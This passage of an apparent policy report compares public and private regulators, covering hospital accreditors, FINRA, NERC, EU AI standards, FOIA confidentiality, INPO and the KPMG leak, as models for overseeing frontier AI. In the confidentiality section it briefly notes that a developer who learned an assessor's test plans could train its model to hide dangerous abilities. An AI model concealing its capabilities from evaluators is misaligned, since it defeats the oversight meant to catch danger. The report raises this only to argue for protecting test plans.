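Even two equally good inspectors would often disagree. Suppose a hospital has two serious deficiencies and each inspector has a 60% chance of finding each one. When the second inspector finds something, there is about a 50% chance that the first missed at least part of it. The actual figure was 88%, so the accreditors were probably less thorough than the state. Sending a second state team to some of the same hospitals would have given a firmer answer.

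CMS has also found accreditors warning hospitals before a visit, against its policy, and selling them consulting services, often just before an inspection. A rule it issued in June 2026 bans practice inspections in the 12 months before a hospital's accreditation is due for renewal (CMS, 2026). But the rule also phases out the 60-day re-checks, which CMS had suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Instead, state inspectors will accompany accreditors on some visits, according to AHA, the hospitals' trade association. The accreditor will know when state inspectors are present, so these visits may show how well it can inspect but not how well it usually does. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors under the old scheme did not expect re-checks.

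Private accreditors added capacity quickly in one case. Congress opened dialysis clinics to private accreditation in 2018, and CMS approved the first program in January 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2021, accreditors covered 386 clinics, only 5% of the country's total, and reported just two overdue inspections. An agency that needed a new law or budget to hire inspectors might have struggled to expand as quickly.

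### How long it takes to write a rule

The new rule on hospital accreditors shows how slowly an agency can act. CMS began looking into accreditors' consulting after a Wall Street Journal article in September 2017. It asked for public comments in December 2018, proposed a rule in February 2024 and issued the final version in June 2026, according to its *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026). The rule takes effect in June 2027, almost ten years after the article. If an AI agency took that long, the models that prompted its rules would be out of use before the rules took effect.

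Agencies can act faster in an emergency. In May 2021, CMS issued an interim final rule requiring nursing homes to report COVID-19 vaccinations. Such a rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments.

The SEC, a government agency, and FINRA, a private regulator, both regulate stockbrokers. The table compares how long they spent on three rules each.

| Rule | Written by | First public draft | Sent to SEC | Approved | Firms must comply |
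|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers must act in customers' best interest | SEC | Apr. 2018 | n/a | June 2019 | June 2020 |
| Trades must settle in one day | SEC | Feb. 2022 | n/a | Feb. 2023 | May 2024 |
| Companies must disclose serious cyberattacks | SEC | Mar. 2022 | n/a | July 2023 | Dec. 2023 |
| Brokers may freeze payments if they suspect exploitation of an older customer | FINRA | Oct. 2015 | Oct. 2016 | Feb. 2017 | Feb. 2018 |
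| Collateral for certain mortgage-bond trades | FINRA | Jan. 2014 | Oct. 2015 | June 2016 | May 2024 |
| Extra restrictions on firms with records of misconduct | FINRA | May 2019 | Nov. 2020 | July 2021 | Jan. 2022 |

The SEC took 12 to 16 months from first draft to approval, and FINRA took 16 to 29. Six rules are too few to show that FINRA is generally slower, and the SEC may have spent longer preparing before it published anything. But these times don't suggest that a private regulator writes major rules faster.

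Most of FINRA's delays came before the SEC's review. FINRA spent 12 to 21 months consulting on and revising its drafts before it sent them to the SEC, whose review took four to eight months. Federal law also limits how long that review can take. Once FINRA files a proposal, the SEC has 15 days to publish it and then normally 45 days to approve it, reject it or begin a longer review. With all extensions, the SEC can take up to 240 days after publication, and the rule counts as approved if the SEC misses the final deadline. Thomas's estimate of a few months for a major FINRA rule fits the SEC's review but leaves out the time FINRA spends on consultation and revision.

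FINRA is clearly faster with minor changes, but only because a statute lets it skip prior approval for them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that writes mandatory reliability standards for the power grid, has acted very slowly in some cases and very quickly in others. Its standards normally need a two-thirds vote of industry representatives and then approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest. Federal and NERC investigators recommended better protection against cold, but the industry adopted only voluntary guidelines. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standard in August 2021, six months after another freeze left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. Companies had to comply from April 2023, 12 years after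 the 2011 freeze.

NERC moved much faster when FERC set a deadline. In April 2013, gunmen badly damaged an electrical substation in California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting such sites, and NERC did so in 77. FERC then took six months to approve it. Unlike the SEC, FERC has no legal deadline for such decisions.

### Europe's late AI standards

Private bodies were also late with the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The standards were due by August 2025, but the associations postponed them to 2026, as Adam Leon Smith explained in a newsletter.

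Many people have to agree on each standard. The committee includes representatives of large and small companies, universities and civil society groups. CEN and CENELEC call this the broadest participation European AI standardization has ever had. A draft goes through working groups, then a public consultation, and normally a formal vote.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then be left for the standard's next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS Law. Even with the faster process, several standards are now expected only by April 2027 (CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines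 amid delays to technical standards*).

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

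The late standards were one reason for the postponement. Cooley, another law firm, says they were the main reason for delaying the duties for stand-alone systems. The Commission's original proposal would have started those duties six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and no later than December 2027. That link suggests the late standards were an important part of the problem.

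But public authorities were late as well. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists governments' delays in naming national regulators and assessment bodies, and a lack of official guidance. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the private standards aren't ready. Companies could have tried to comply without standards, though that would have been harder and riskier.

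There was also political pressure for a delay. The Commission was trying to reduce regulation across the economy, and estimated that postponing the high-risk duties would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. Business groups wanted more time, but many citizens and campaign groups saw no need for it. Legislators eventually dropped the link to the standards and chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are missing. If the standards had been on time, a 16-month postponement would have been much harder to justify, but there would probably still have been pressure for a shorter one.

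A different part of the AI Act moved faster under public management. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier developers. The experts started in the fall of 2024 and the code was published in July 2025, about two months late. Hundreds of organizations commented on the drafts, but they didn't have to agree on the text. The job was also easier in some ways, because the code applies to far fewer companies than the high-risk standards do.

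### What makes a regulator fast

Private status alone doesn't seem to make a regulator much faster. Notified bodies were fast when the law required little but slow when it required more. FINRA's major rules took at least as long as the SEC's. NERC took years over one standard and 77 days over another. The number of people who have to agree, the amount of evidence the law requires and the presence of a deadline explain these differences better than private status does.

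This makes the speed of an industry body like SAFA hard to predict. Three companies can agree on a testing standard fairly quickly if their interests are similar. But the most obvious way to answer complaints that SAFA is a cartel would be to admit Meta, open-source developers and outside groups, each of which would bring its own objections. If SAFA then required broad consensus, it could have the same problem as CEN and CENELEC. Majority voting would be faster, but if the largest developers held most of the votes, they could outvote everyone else.

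Public review need not slow a private regulator much if the reviewing agency has a firm deadline. Hassabis suggests updating tests quarterly, which would be impossible if each update needed eight months of review. Quarterly updates might work if the government approved the general method in advance and let changes to individual tests take effect immediately, much as FINRA's minor rule changes do. The agency would still need enough experts to notice when a minor change made a test easier to pass.

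It also matters whether a regulator is quick to approve products or quick to respond to dangers. Europe's notified bodies were quick to let products onto the market, and those products later had more alerts and recalls. Supporters of private AI regulation mostly promise a quick response to new dangers instead, which could mean stopping a release. The companies that pay for a private regulator benefit whenever it approves a product sooner, but they often lose money when it acts quickly on a danger. In the electricity industry, a new standard was written in 77 days, but only after a federal agency had demanded one.

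## Law and records on confidentiality

Government agencies can legally withhold much more information than supporters of private AI regulation imply, and private regulators sometimes leak information. Both points weaken the supporters' argument that companies will be more open with a body that isn't subject to public-records law.

### How a company's file becomes public

If a frontier developer gives CAISI, the government's testing center, a description of how it trained its latest model, a journalist can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). CAISI must release it unless one of the act's nine exemptions applies. Before deciding to release it, CAISI would normally notify the developer and ask for objections. The journalist can sue if CAISI refuses, and the developer can sue to stop a release.

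Exemption 1 covers classified national-security information. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's discovery that its model can design a pathogen isn't classified merely because it is dangerous. Officials could classify the same finding if it came from CAISI's own tests.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts define a trade secret narrowly, as a valuable secret plan, formula, process or device used in making a product. One court held that an airbag's features and performance didn't qualify, because they described the finished product and not how the company made it. By that reasoning, a developer's training methods would probably be trade secrets, but a list of what the finished model can do would not. The list might still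 be confidential business information, a much broader category that accounts for most lawsuits over the exemption.

### INPO's reports in court

For many years the leading case on information that companies volunteer was about INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspector. INPO collects accounts of equipment failures and mistakes at nuclear plants, partly from candid comments by employees, and sends its members reports analyzing them. It also gave these reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the condition that the NRC not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the advocacy group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for the reports.

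Under a 1974 precedent, business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. A district court twice let the NRC withhold the reports, and an appeals panel reversed it both times. The NRC won the second district court ruling by arguing that disclosure would create "antagonism" and so make the agency less effective, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

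The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The court kept the old test for information that companies are required to provide. But it held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company wouldn't customarily make it public, and nobody has to show that its release would do harm.

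The ruling let the best-known private safety inspector in the United States share its reports with a federal agency and still keep them secret. It also gave companies a reason to prefer voluntary schemes to mandatory ones, because mandatory submissions had weaker protection.

### The Supreme Court drops the harm test

The Supreme Court removed that difference in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper investigating food-stamp fraud, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each of about 321,000 participating stores received in food stamps. After a two-day trial, the district court found the predicted harm to the stores speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. A grocers' trade group appealed after the department decided not to.

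The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the grocers. It held that "confidential" in the 1966 act means private or secret, so a company doesn't have to show substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* turns the ruling into three questions. Does the company customarily keep the information private? If so, did the government expressly or implicitly promise confidentiality? If not, did the government indicate that it would publish the information? Under this guide, a developer's secret remains confidential even if the agency said nothing about it. The executive order of June 2026 puts developers that share their models in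 the strongest position because it promises them confidentiality.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in a partial dissent, wanted to keep some requirement of harm. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*, the dissenters worried that companies and agencies would exaggerate their efforts to keep information secret so they could hide information that would help the public and harm no one if released. A 2016 amendment to FOIA partly meets this concern by requiring an agency to foresee harm from a release before it withholds a record. But courts disagree about what counts as harm. Courts in Washington and New York have looked for genuine harm to the company's business, while one in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough.

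### What remains of the private advantage

An agency still can't promise complete secrecy, partly because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained" from someone outside the government. In 1969 a court ordered the Veterans Administration to release the results of its hearing aid tests because government staff had done the tests on government equipment. CAISI's test scores could fall outside the exemption for the same reason. But the exemption can cover an agency's notes if they would reveal what a company told it. A court let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold its staff's comments on Boeing's 737 MAX for this reason.

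There is a bigger gap in protection for information that would embarrass a company. A court ruled in 2013 that harm to a company's reputation doesn't by itself make information commercial, but the line isn't clear. In January 2021 a federal court in Washington let the government withhold a report on a bank's controls against money laundering. Three weeks later a court in New York found that the government hadn't shown that details of Volkswagen's compliance program were commercial, because it hadn't connected them with anything like sales figures or inventories. A developer that told an agency about a breakdown in its safety procedures couldn't be sure which approach a judge would take.

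FOIA also doesn't let an agency withhold information from Congress, and a later administration could announce that it would publish similar material in future. A private body avoids some of this uncertainty as long as it doesn't give copies to the government. A private regulator supervised by an agency loses much of that benefit, since the agency will want to see its files.

Congress could close most of these gaps for a public agency, as it has already done for bank supervisors, whose examination reports have their own FOIA exemption. A private regulator therefore offers developers little extra protection for training methods and other trade secrets, and the most for embarrassing safety failures, which the public has the best reason to know about.

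### What INPO shows the government and the public

INPO periodically evaluates every American nuclear plant. It sends the utility a written report, and the utility replies to each criticism. INPO also rates the plants and shares the ratings with the chief executives of its member companies at a closed annual meeting. The public sees neither the reports nor the ratings.

The NRC sees more of INPO's findings than the public does but keeps few of them. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations, record that they had done so, and check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem INPO had found. But they could not take possession of the reports or use them as a basis for regulatory action.

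The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO sets out a similar arrangement. NRC staff can read the evaluations at the plant or at INPO's Atlanta offices, and can ask to watch an evaluation if the utility agrees. The NRC is to pursue INPO's findings itself only when there is a significant safety problem and it has no other reasonable way to do its job. The agreement isn't legally binding, so the NRC may depart from it if necessary.

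FOIA applies only to records that an agency has, so a journalist cannot use it to get a report that an inspector reads and hands back. Even reports that the NRC keeps are hard to get. In 2019 someone repeated a request for INPO records that the agency had first received in 2008. The NRC (2019) replied that it had answered the first request by withholding every record it could find, under Exemption 4, and that it had been unable to find 13 others. Its staff explained that their agreement with INPO did not give them access to one type of report on operating experience.

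INPO's secrecy has also reduced what the NRC publishes. The NRC issues public notices to warn plants about problems that may affect several of them. GAO found about 12 occasions over two years when the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued roughly 180 notices in the same period, so about one potential notice in 16 was never issued. One of the unissued notices would have described faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants that could have disabled a safety system.

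The plants did get the warning, and much of the factual information was in reports that utilities must file publicly. But residents near a fourth plant with the same valve would have had trouble finding out that the NRC considered it a wider problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done. The 2007 agreement adopts this only in part. It says the NRC can't decline to issue a notice solely because INPO has dealt with the problem, but can consider that as one factor.

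Some evidence suggests that private inspections have also replaced public ones. In 1982 the NRC reduced its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar evaluations. But in 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections.

Public Citizen reached a harsher conclusion after it obtained 56 of INPO's secret reports and compared them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. It claimed that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas that INPO evaluated, according to *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* in Energy Daily. *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* in the Los Angeles Times reported more cautiously that the NRC had "apparently" neither investigated the problems nor made them public. The comparison can't show what NRC inspectors knew but didn't write down, and NRC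 staff told GAO that they already knew of any significant problem in INPO's reports. Still, outsiders could not have raised the question without the leaked reports.

### Does secrecy produce candor?

INPO's case for secrecy is that plant workers will describe their own mistakes more honestly if they don't expect newspapers to report them. A utility might also dispute every criticism if opponents of nuclear power could quote the report. This is plausible, but there isn't much direct evidence for it. A good test would compare what plants admitted before and after a change in disclosure rules, but INPO's reports have always been secret.

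The long lawsuit offers weak evidence that private bodies keep sharing information when secrecy is in doubt. An appeals panel first ruled against the NRC in 1987, so for the next five years INPO had reason to fear that its reports would become public. Yet GAO found that the NRC was still receiving new INPO reports in 1989 and 1990. INPO may have expected to win in the end, though, and it might have stopped sharing if a court had ordered the NRC to release any reports.

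Aviation offers better evidence from a public program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can use it to report mistakes and near misses confidentially. The FAA pays for the program, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

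The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to a neutral agency, and NASA took over the next year. NASA has since received more than two million reports. Nobody can say exactly how many of the people who filed them would have kept quiet without confidentiality, and some must have reported because of the protection from penalties. But the program shows that a government agency can win the trust of the people it needs to hear from, at least if it isn't the agency that punishes them.

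NASA publishes the event but keeps the reporter's identity secret, while INPO keeps both from the public. If the aim is to get honest accounts from employees, NASA's approach achieves much of it while withholding less from the public. It would be harder to copy for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Readers of a report that "a large developer" had lost track of a group of AI agents might identify the company within a day, though the employee who reported it could still remain anonymous.

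### The KPMG leak

Secrecy is only useful to a regulator if its staff can keep secrets. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC, to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. Each year the board examines a sample of each large firm's audits, and it keeps its choices secret so that the firm can't fix up the files beforehand.

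KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the board, and he brought confidential documents with him, including a list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, people still working at the board passed on more of its plans. One of them, Jeffrey Wada, was hoping for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the information to re-check audits before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it.

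In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered charges that its staff had cheated on training exams. In March of that year a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. Prosecutors had treated the inspection plans as the board's property. In December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulation weren't property under the fraud laws. The ruling seriously weakened the legal theory behind the KPMG convictions.

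A separate statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authorization, but the board's staff aren't federal employees. A law that gives private AI assessors access to developers' secrets should therefore explicitly make leaking them a crime. It should also cover the assessors' own test plans, because a developer that learned which dangerous abilities an assessor planned to look for could train its model to hide them.

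Public agencies have the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaking of Data on Nuclear Plant Hazards Alleged* (1987) reports that the NRC's chief investigator told Congress that someone, apparently in a commissioner's office, had leaked documents about safety defects at a Louisiana nuclear plant to the company that owned it. The investigator thought the leak gave the company a "tremendous advantage" in the inquiry that followed. In both cases the information went to the people the regulator was supposed to be inspecting, and no public-records exemption protects against that.

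### Whom disclosure would harm

An assessment of a frontier model might include details of how the developer trained it, a finding that it can break into a bank's software, and an account of how managers ignored a warning about it. All three could be called confidential, but for very different reasons.

Publishing a model's training details would mostly harm the developer, because competitors could copy them without paying for the research. The public would usually gain little. Sometimes a detail matters for safety, for instance if training had taught the model to hide its reasoning. An assessor could normally explain the problem without revealing the whole method.

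The finding about bank software might do the developer little harm, and might even attract customers. But the bank's customers would be at risk if criminals learned how the attack worked before the bank had fixed the flaw. Complete secrecy would hurt them too, since the bank can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Security researchers often deal with this by telling the software's maker first and publishing later. That works less well for biological dangers, which a software update can't fix, so the details might have to stay secret indefinitely. The public could still learn that the model had failed a biological test and what the developer had done about it.

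Publishing an employee's ignored warning would embarrass the developer and perhaps help someone suing it, but it would do little harm to anyone else. Customers could decide whether to trust the company, and other developers could check whether they had made the same mistake. The best argument for secrecy is that employees may stop writing warnings down if every warning is publicized. Withholding the employee's name and giving the developer time to fix the problem first would address much of that concern while still disclosing the failure.

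These categories overlap, which gives a developer some room to abuse them. If an account of an ignored warning includes a few technical details, the developer can claim that the entire account is a security risk, so it matters a great deal who decides what to remove.

### The confidentiality clauses in Illinois and California

In Illinois, the developer decides what to keep confidential in its yearly outside audits, which begin in 2028. The auditor must follow the developer's confidentiality requirements. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer may redact the finished report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then publishes the redacted report with a summary.

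The two state offices that receive the report also get the redacted version, and the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the original. This is a serious weakness, because protecting a trade secret from competitors is no reason to hide it from the attorney general. An official who suspects that a blacked-out paragraph describes a safety failure has only the developer's explanation, which must state what kind of material was removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. The developer must also keep the original for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so a court could presumably demand it later.

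The Illinois law at least does not permit redactions to avoid embarrassment. Its rules on what may be redacted would be roughly right if the state could check the redactions.

California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, allows similar redactions in the documents that developers publish. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the law exempts these reports from California's public-records act. Starting in 2027, the office is to publish a yearly summary of incidents with the developers' names removed.

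SB 813, which sets up California's system of AI auditors, covers secrecy in less detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the grounds on which the state could suspend an auditor under the bill. Leaking a developer's secrets isn't specifically listed, but a general clause about conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity would probably cover it. The committee also quotes Anthropic's proposal, under which evaluators couldn't copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but could publish their concerns about the developer's conduct. This proposal comes closer than anything in the Illinois law to separating trade secrets from embarrassing failures.

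### A body with access to every lab

Exempting records from public-records requests does not protect them from theft by criminals or foreign governments. Vinh Nguyen (formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations article that a standards body with early access to every frontier model would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". They point out that FINRA, the usual model for such a body, has never produced an examination that was itself a national-security asset, but an AI body would quickly produce one.

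They warn that if the body became too secretive, it could turn into an arm of the intelligence agencies without the legal protections that govern those agencies. They also warn that if it avoided sensitive subjects, some dangerous capabilities would go unexamined, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary.

A public agency with the same access would be just as attractive a target, and governments have a poor record on security too. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen records on about 21 million people from its personnel office, including background checks for security clearances. But the government already has secure buildings, cleared staff and counterintelligence officers. A private body would need government help to get cleared staff, so it couldn't be fully private in its most sensitive work.

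Dividing the work among several private verifiers would limit the damage from any one breach, but it would also give spies more places to try. If a single body served six developers and had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the expected loss would be 0.12 developers' secrets a year. Six separate verifiers with the same 2% chance would have the same expected loss. A single body would risk losing everything at once, though it could afford much better security, while a small verifier's chance of a breach might be well above 2%. (These figures are only for illustration.)

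It probably matters more whether the secrets leave the developer's building. An assessor can test a model on the developer's computers without ever holding a copy. A thief who broke into the assessor's office would then get valuable reports and test plans, but not the model. But the developer could watch the tests and perhaps learn how to pass them.

### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem with no private regulator involved. They told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards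 to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

Outsiders can't check that reassurance. They had more information when Anthropic published a separate set of results on November 30, including a new attack on some of the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers quickly assessed the attack and found that it didn't break the US standards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that such work should be disclosed carefully but not slowed down, since other countries and companies may make the same discoveries.

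FOIA evidently didn't deter the companies from telling the government about the unpublished weaknesses. But this is only one case, and an easy one, because the findings reflected badly on old encryption and not on the companies. It doesn't show whether a developer would volunteer a serious failure of its own safeguards. The case does suggest a limit on private regulators. A private regulator could have kept the findings secret, but it couldn't have classified them or ordered federal agencies to replace their encryption, so it would have had to tell the government anyway.

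## Case histories from nuclear power, stockbroking and aircraft

Private overseers have worked alongside a federal agency for decades in American nuclear power, stockbroking and aircraft manufacturing. Each industry has had failures serious enough to prompt long inquiries, which recorded what the overseers knew beforehand, what they did about it, and who finally stepped in.

### How INPO works

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned many people against nuclear power and hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own safety standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their executives feared that another bad accident anywhere could close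 every plant in the country. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely admiring account of INPO, takes its title from that fear.

INPO sends teams to watch people work at each plant. The teams, which include staff from other utilities, compare what they see with INPO's written objectives for operations, maintenance and other areas. They then present their findings to the utility's senior executives. In the 1980s INPO placed each plant in one of five categories and made extra visits to those near the bottom.

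INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at INPO's closed annual meeting. The executive with the worst plant has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

Insurance adds some financial pressure. In 1984 the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), required one utility, Philadelphia Electric, to let it see INPO's reports as a condition of coverage. A bad report could therefore mean a higher premium or, in principle, no coverage.

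### Peach Bottom

Neither embarrassment nor insurance was enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a history of INPO's warnings, and the company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to correct their staff and doubted headquarters would support them if they did. A year later INPO put the plant in its lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive several times and met him privately, and an INPO team returned to check progress. In the fall of 1986 INPO inspected again, saw improvement in some areas, and moved the plant up to the second-lowest category.

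Less than five months later, on March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Employees told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's inspectors had missed this behavior, perhaps because operators stayed awake during inspections. It was noticed by six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. They complained to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC.

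INPO had identified the plant's weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but it couldn't make the company fix it. NEIL apparently didn't force a fix either, although under the 1984 agreement it should have received INPO's worst reports.

The company still resisted INPO after the shutdown. In October 1987 its chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was bringing up these problems when the company had just reorganized. The company also refused at first to let INPO read the interviews about sleeping operators, and agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts.

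Pate wrote to the board that the operators had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. The president and the chief executive both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989. INPO's bluntness probably contributed to their departure, but the plant had already been idle for most of a year, and the NRC, which also blamed headquarters, had to approve any restart.

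### Fewer shutdowns, and a near miss

American reactors became much more reliable after INPO began its work. In 2010 James Ellis, then its president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical reactor had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s. The rate had fallen to about once a year by the early 1990s, and by 2010 a typical reactor went the whole year without an automatic shutdown. These shutdowns usually follow a fault or a mistake, so the decline is good evidence that plants were running better.

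It's much harder to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to equipment and training and expanded its program of stationing inspectors permanently at plants. Operators also gained experience. INPO and the NRC both oversaw every plant, so no group of reactors had only one of them.

Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour loses $720,000 in sales each day it is shut down. Utilities might therefore have followed INPO's advice on preventing shutdowns even under very little pressure.

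The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a better test, because the safe course there was to shut down. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the tops of reactors like this one, and its staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

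The leak had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant without recognizing the danger. The NRC's inspector general later found that a desire to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to delay the shutdown. INPO's record is therefore most impressive where safe operation was also profitable. Davis-Besse also shows that the government agency behind a private regulator may have ample legal power and still hesitate to use it when that would cost a company money.

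### The Nasdaq dealers

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, regulated American stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers known as market makers quoted a price at which they would buy each Nasdaq stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The difference, called the spread, was their profit and the investor's cost.

Most prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. According to a 1996 SEC report, dealers widely followed a convention of quoting many stocks only in even eighths, such as $20¼ and $20½. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more. If competition had narrowed it to 12.5 cents, someone who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them would have saved $125.

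The NASD knew about the convention by June 1990, when one of its committees discussed it. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said dealers who narrowed a spread would get phone calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, which didn't investigate.

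In 1994 the press reported an academic study suggesting the dealers were tacitly colluding. The NASD responded with public denials and research meant to discredit the study. It sometimes tested a subject privately before hiring an outside economist, and in one contract it kept the right to block publication for a payment of $1,000.

Peer pressure at INPO was supposed to make careless companies safer, but Nasdaq dealers used it to punish anyone who offered customers a better price. An industry will use its influence over members to protect whatever interests they share, and the dealers shared an interest in keeping a wide spread between buying and selling prices.

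Dealers also had a large say in discipline. Committees of industry members decided whether the NASD's staff could bring a case, and then judged it. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases against its larger firms for refusing to trade at prices they had quoted. In 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned, it brought 13. Meanwhile it devoted substantial resources to investigating firms that used an automated system to trade against the dealers' quotes, a practice the dealers disliked.

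The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996, its harshest action ever against a stock exchange, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. Without admitting or denying the findings, the NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. It also gave outsiders a majority on its board and took away the industry committees' power to veto cases. The SEC did eventually use the power that William Douglas had wanted it to hold in reserve, but six years after the NASD's own committee had discussed the problem.

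### Stanford and Madoff

These reforms reduced the dealers' influence, but the NASD and later FINRA still missed two enormous Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. Allen Stanford ran one of them. His brokerage sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, and the certificates paid far more than the safe investments supposedly backing them could have earned.

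*Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that the NASD received credible warnings about the certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. In one, a five-page letter, the SEC's Fort Worth office called the returns "too good to be true". The NASD's Dallas staff cut their investigation short because they weren't sure that offshore certificates counted as securities. They did charge the firm with advertising violations, and it paid a $10,000 fine.

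FINRA began to investigate the certificates as a possible fraud only in January 2008. Investors had about $1.5 billion in them in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion by February 2009, when the SEC shut the program down.

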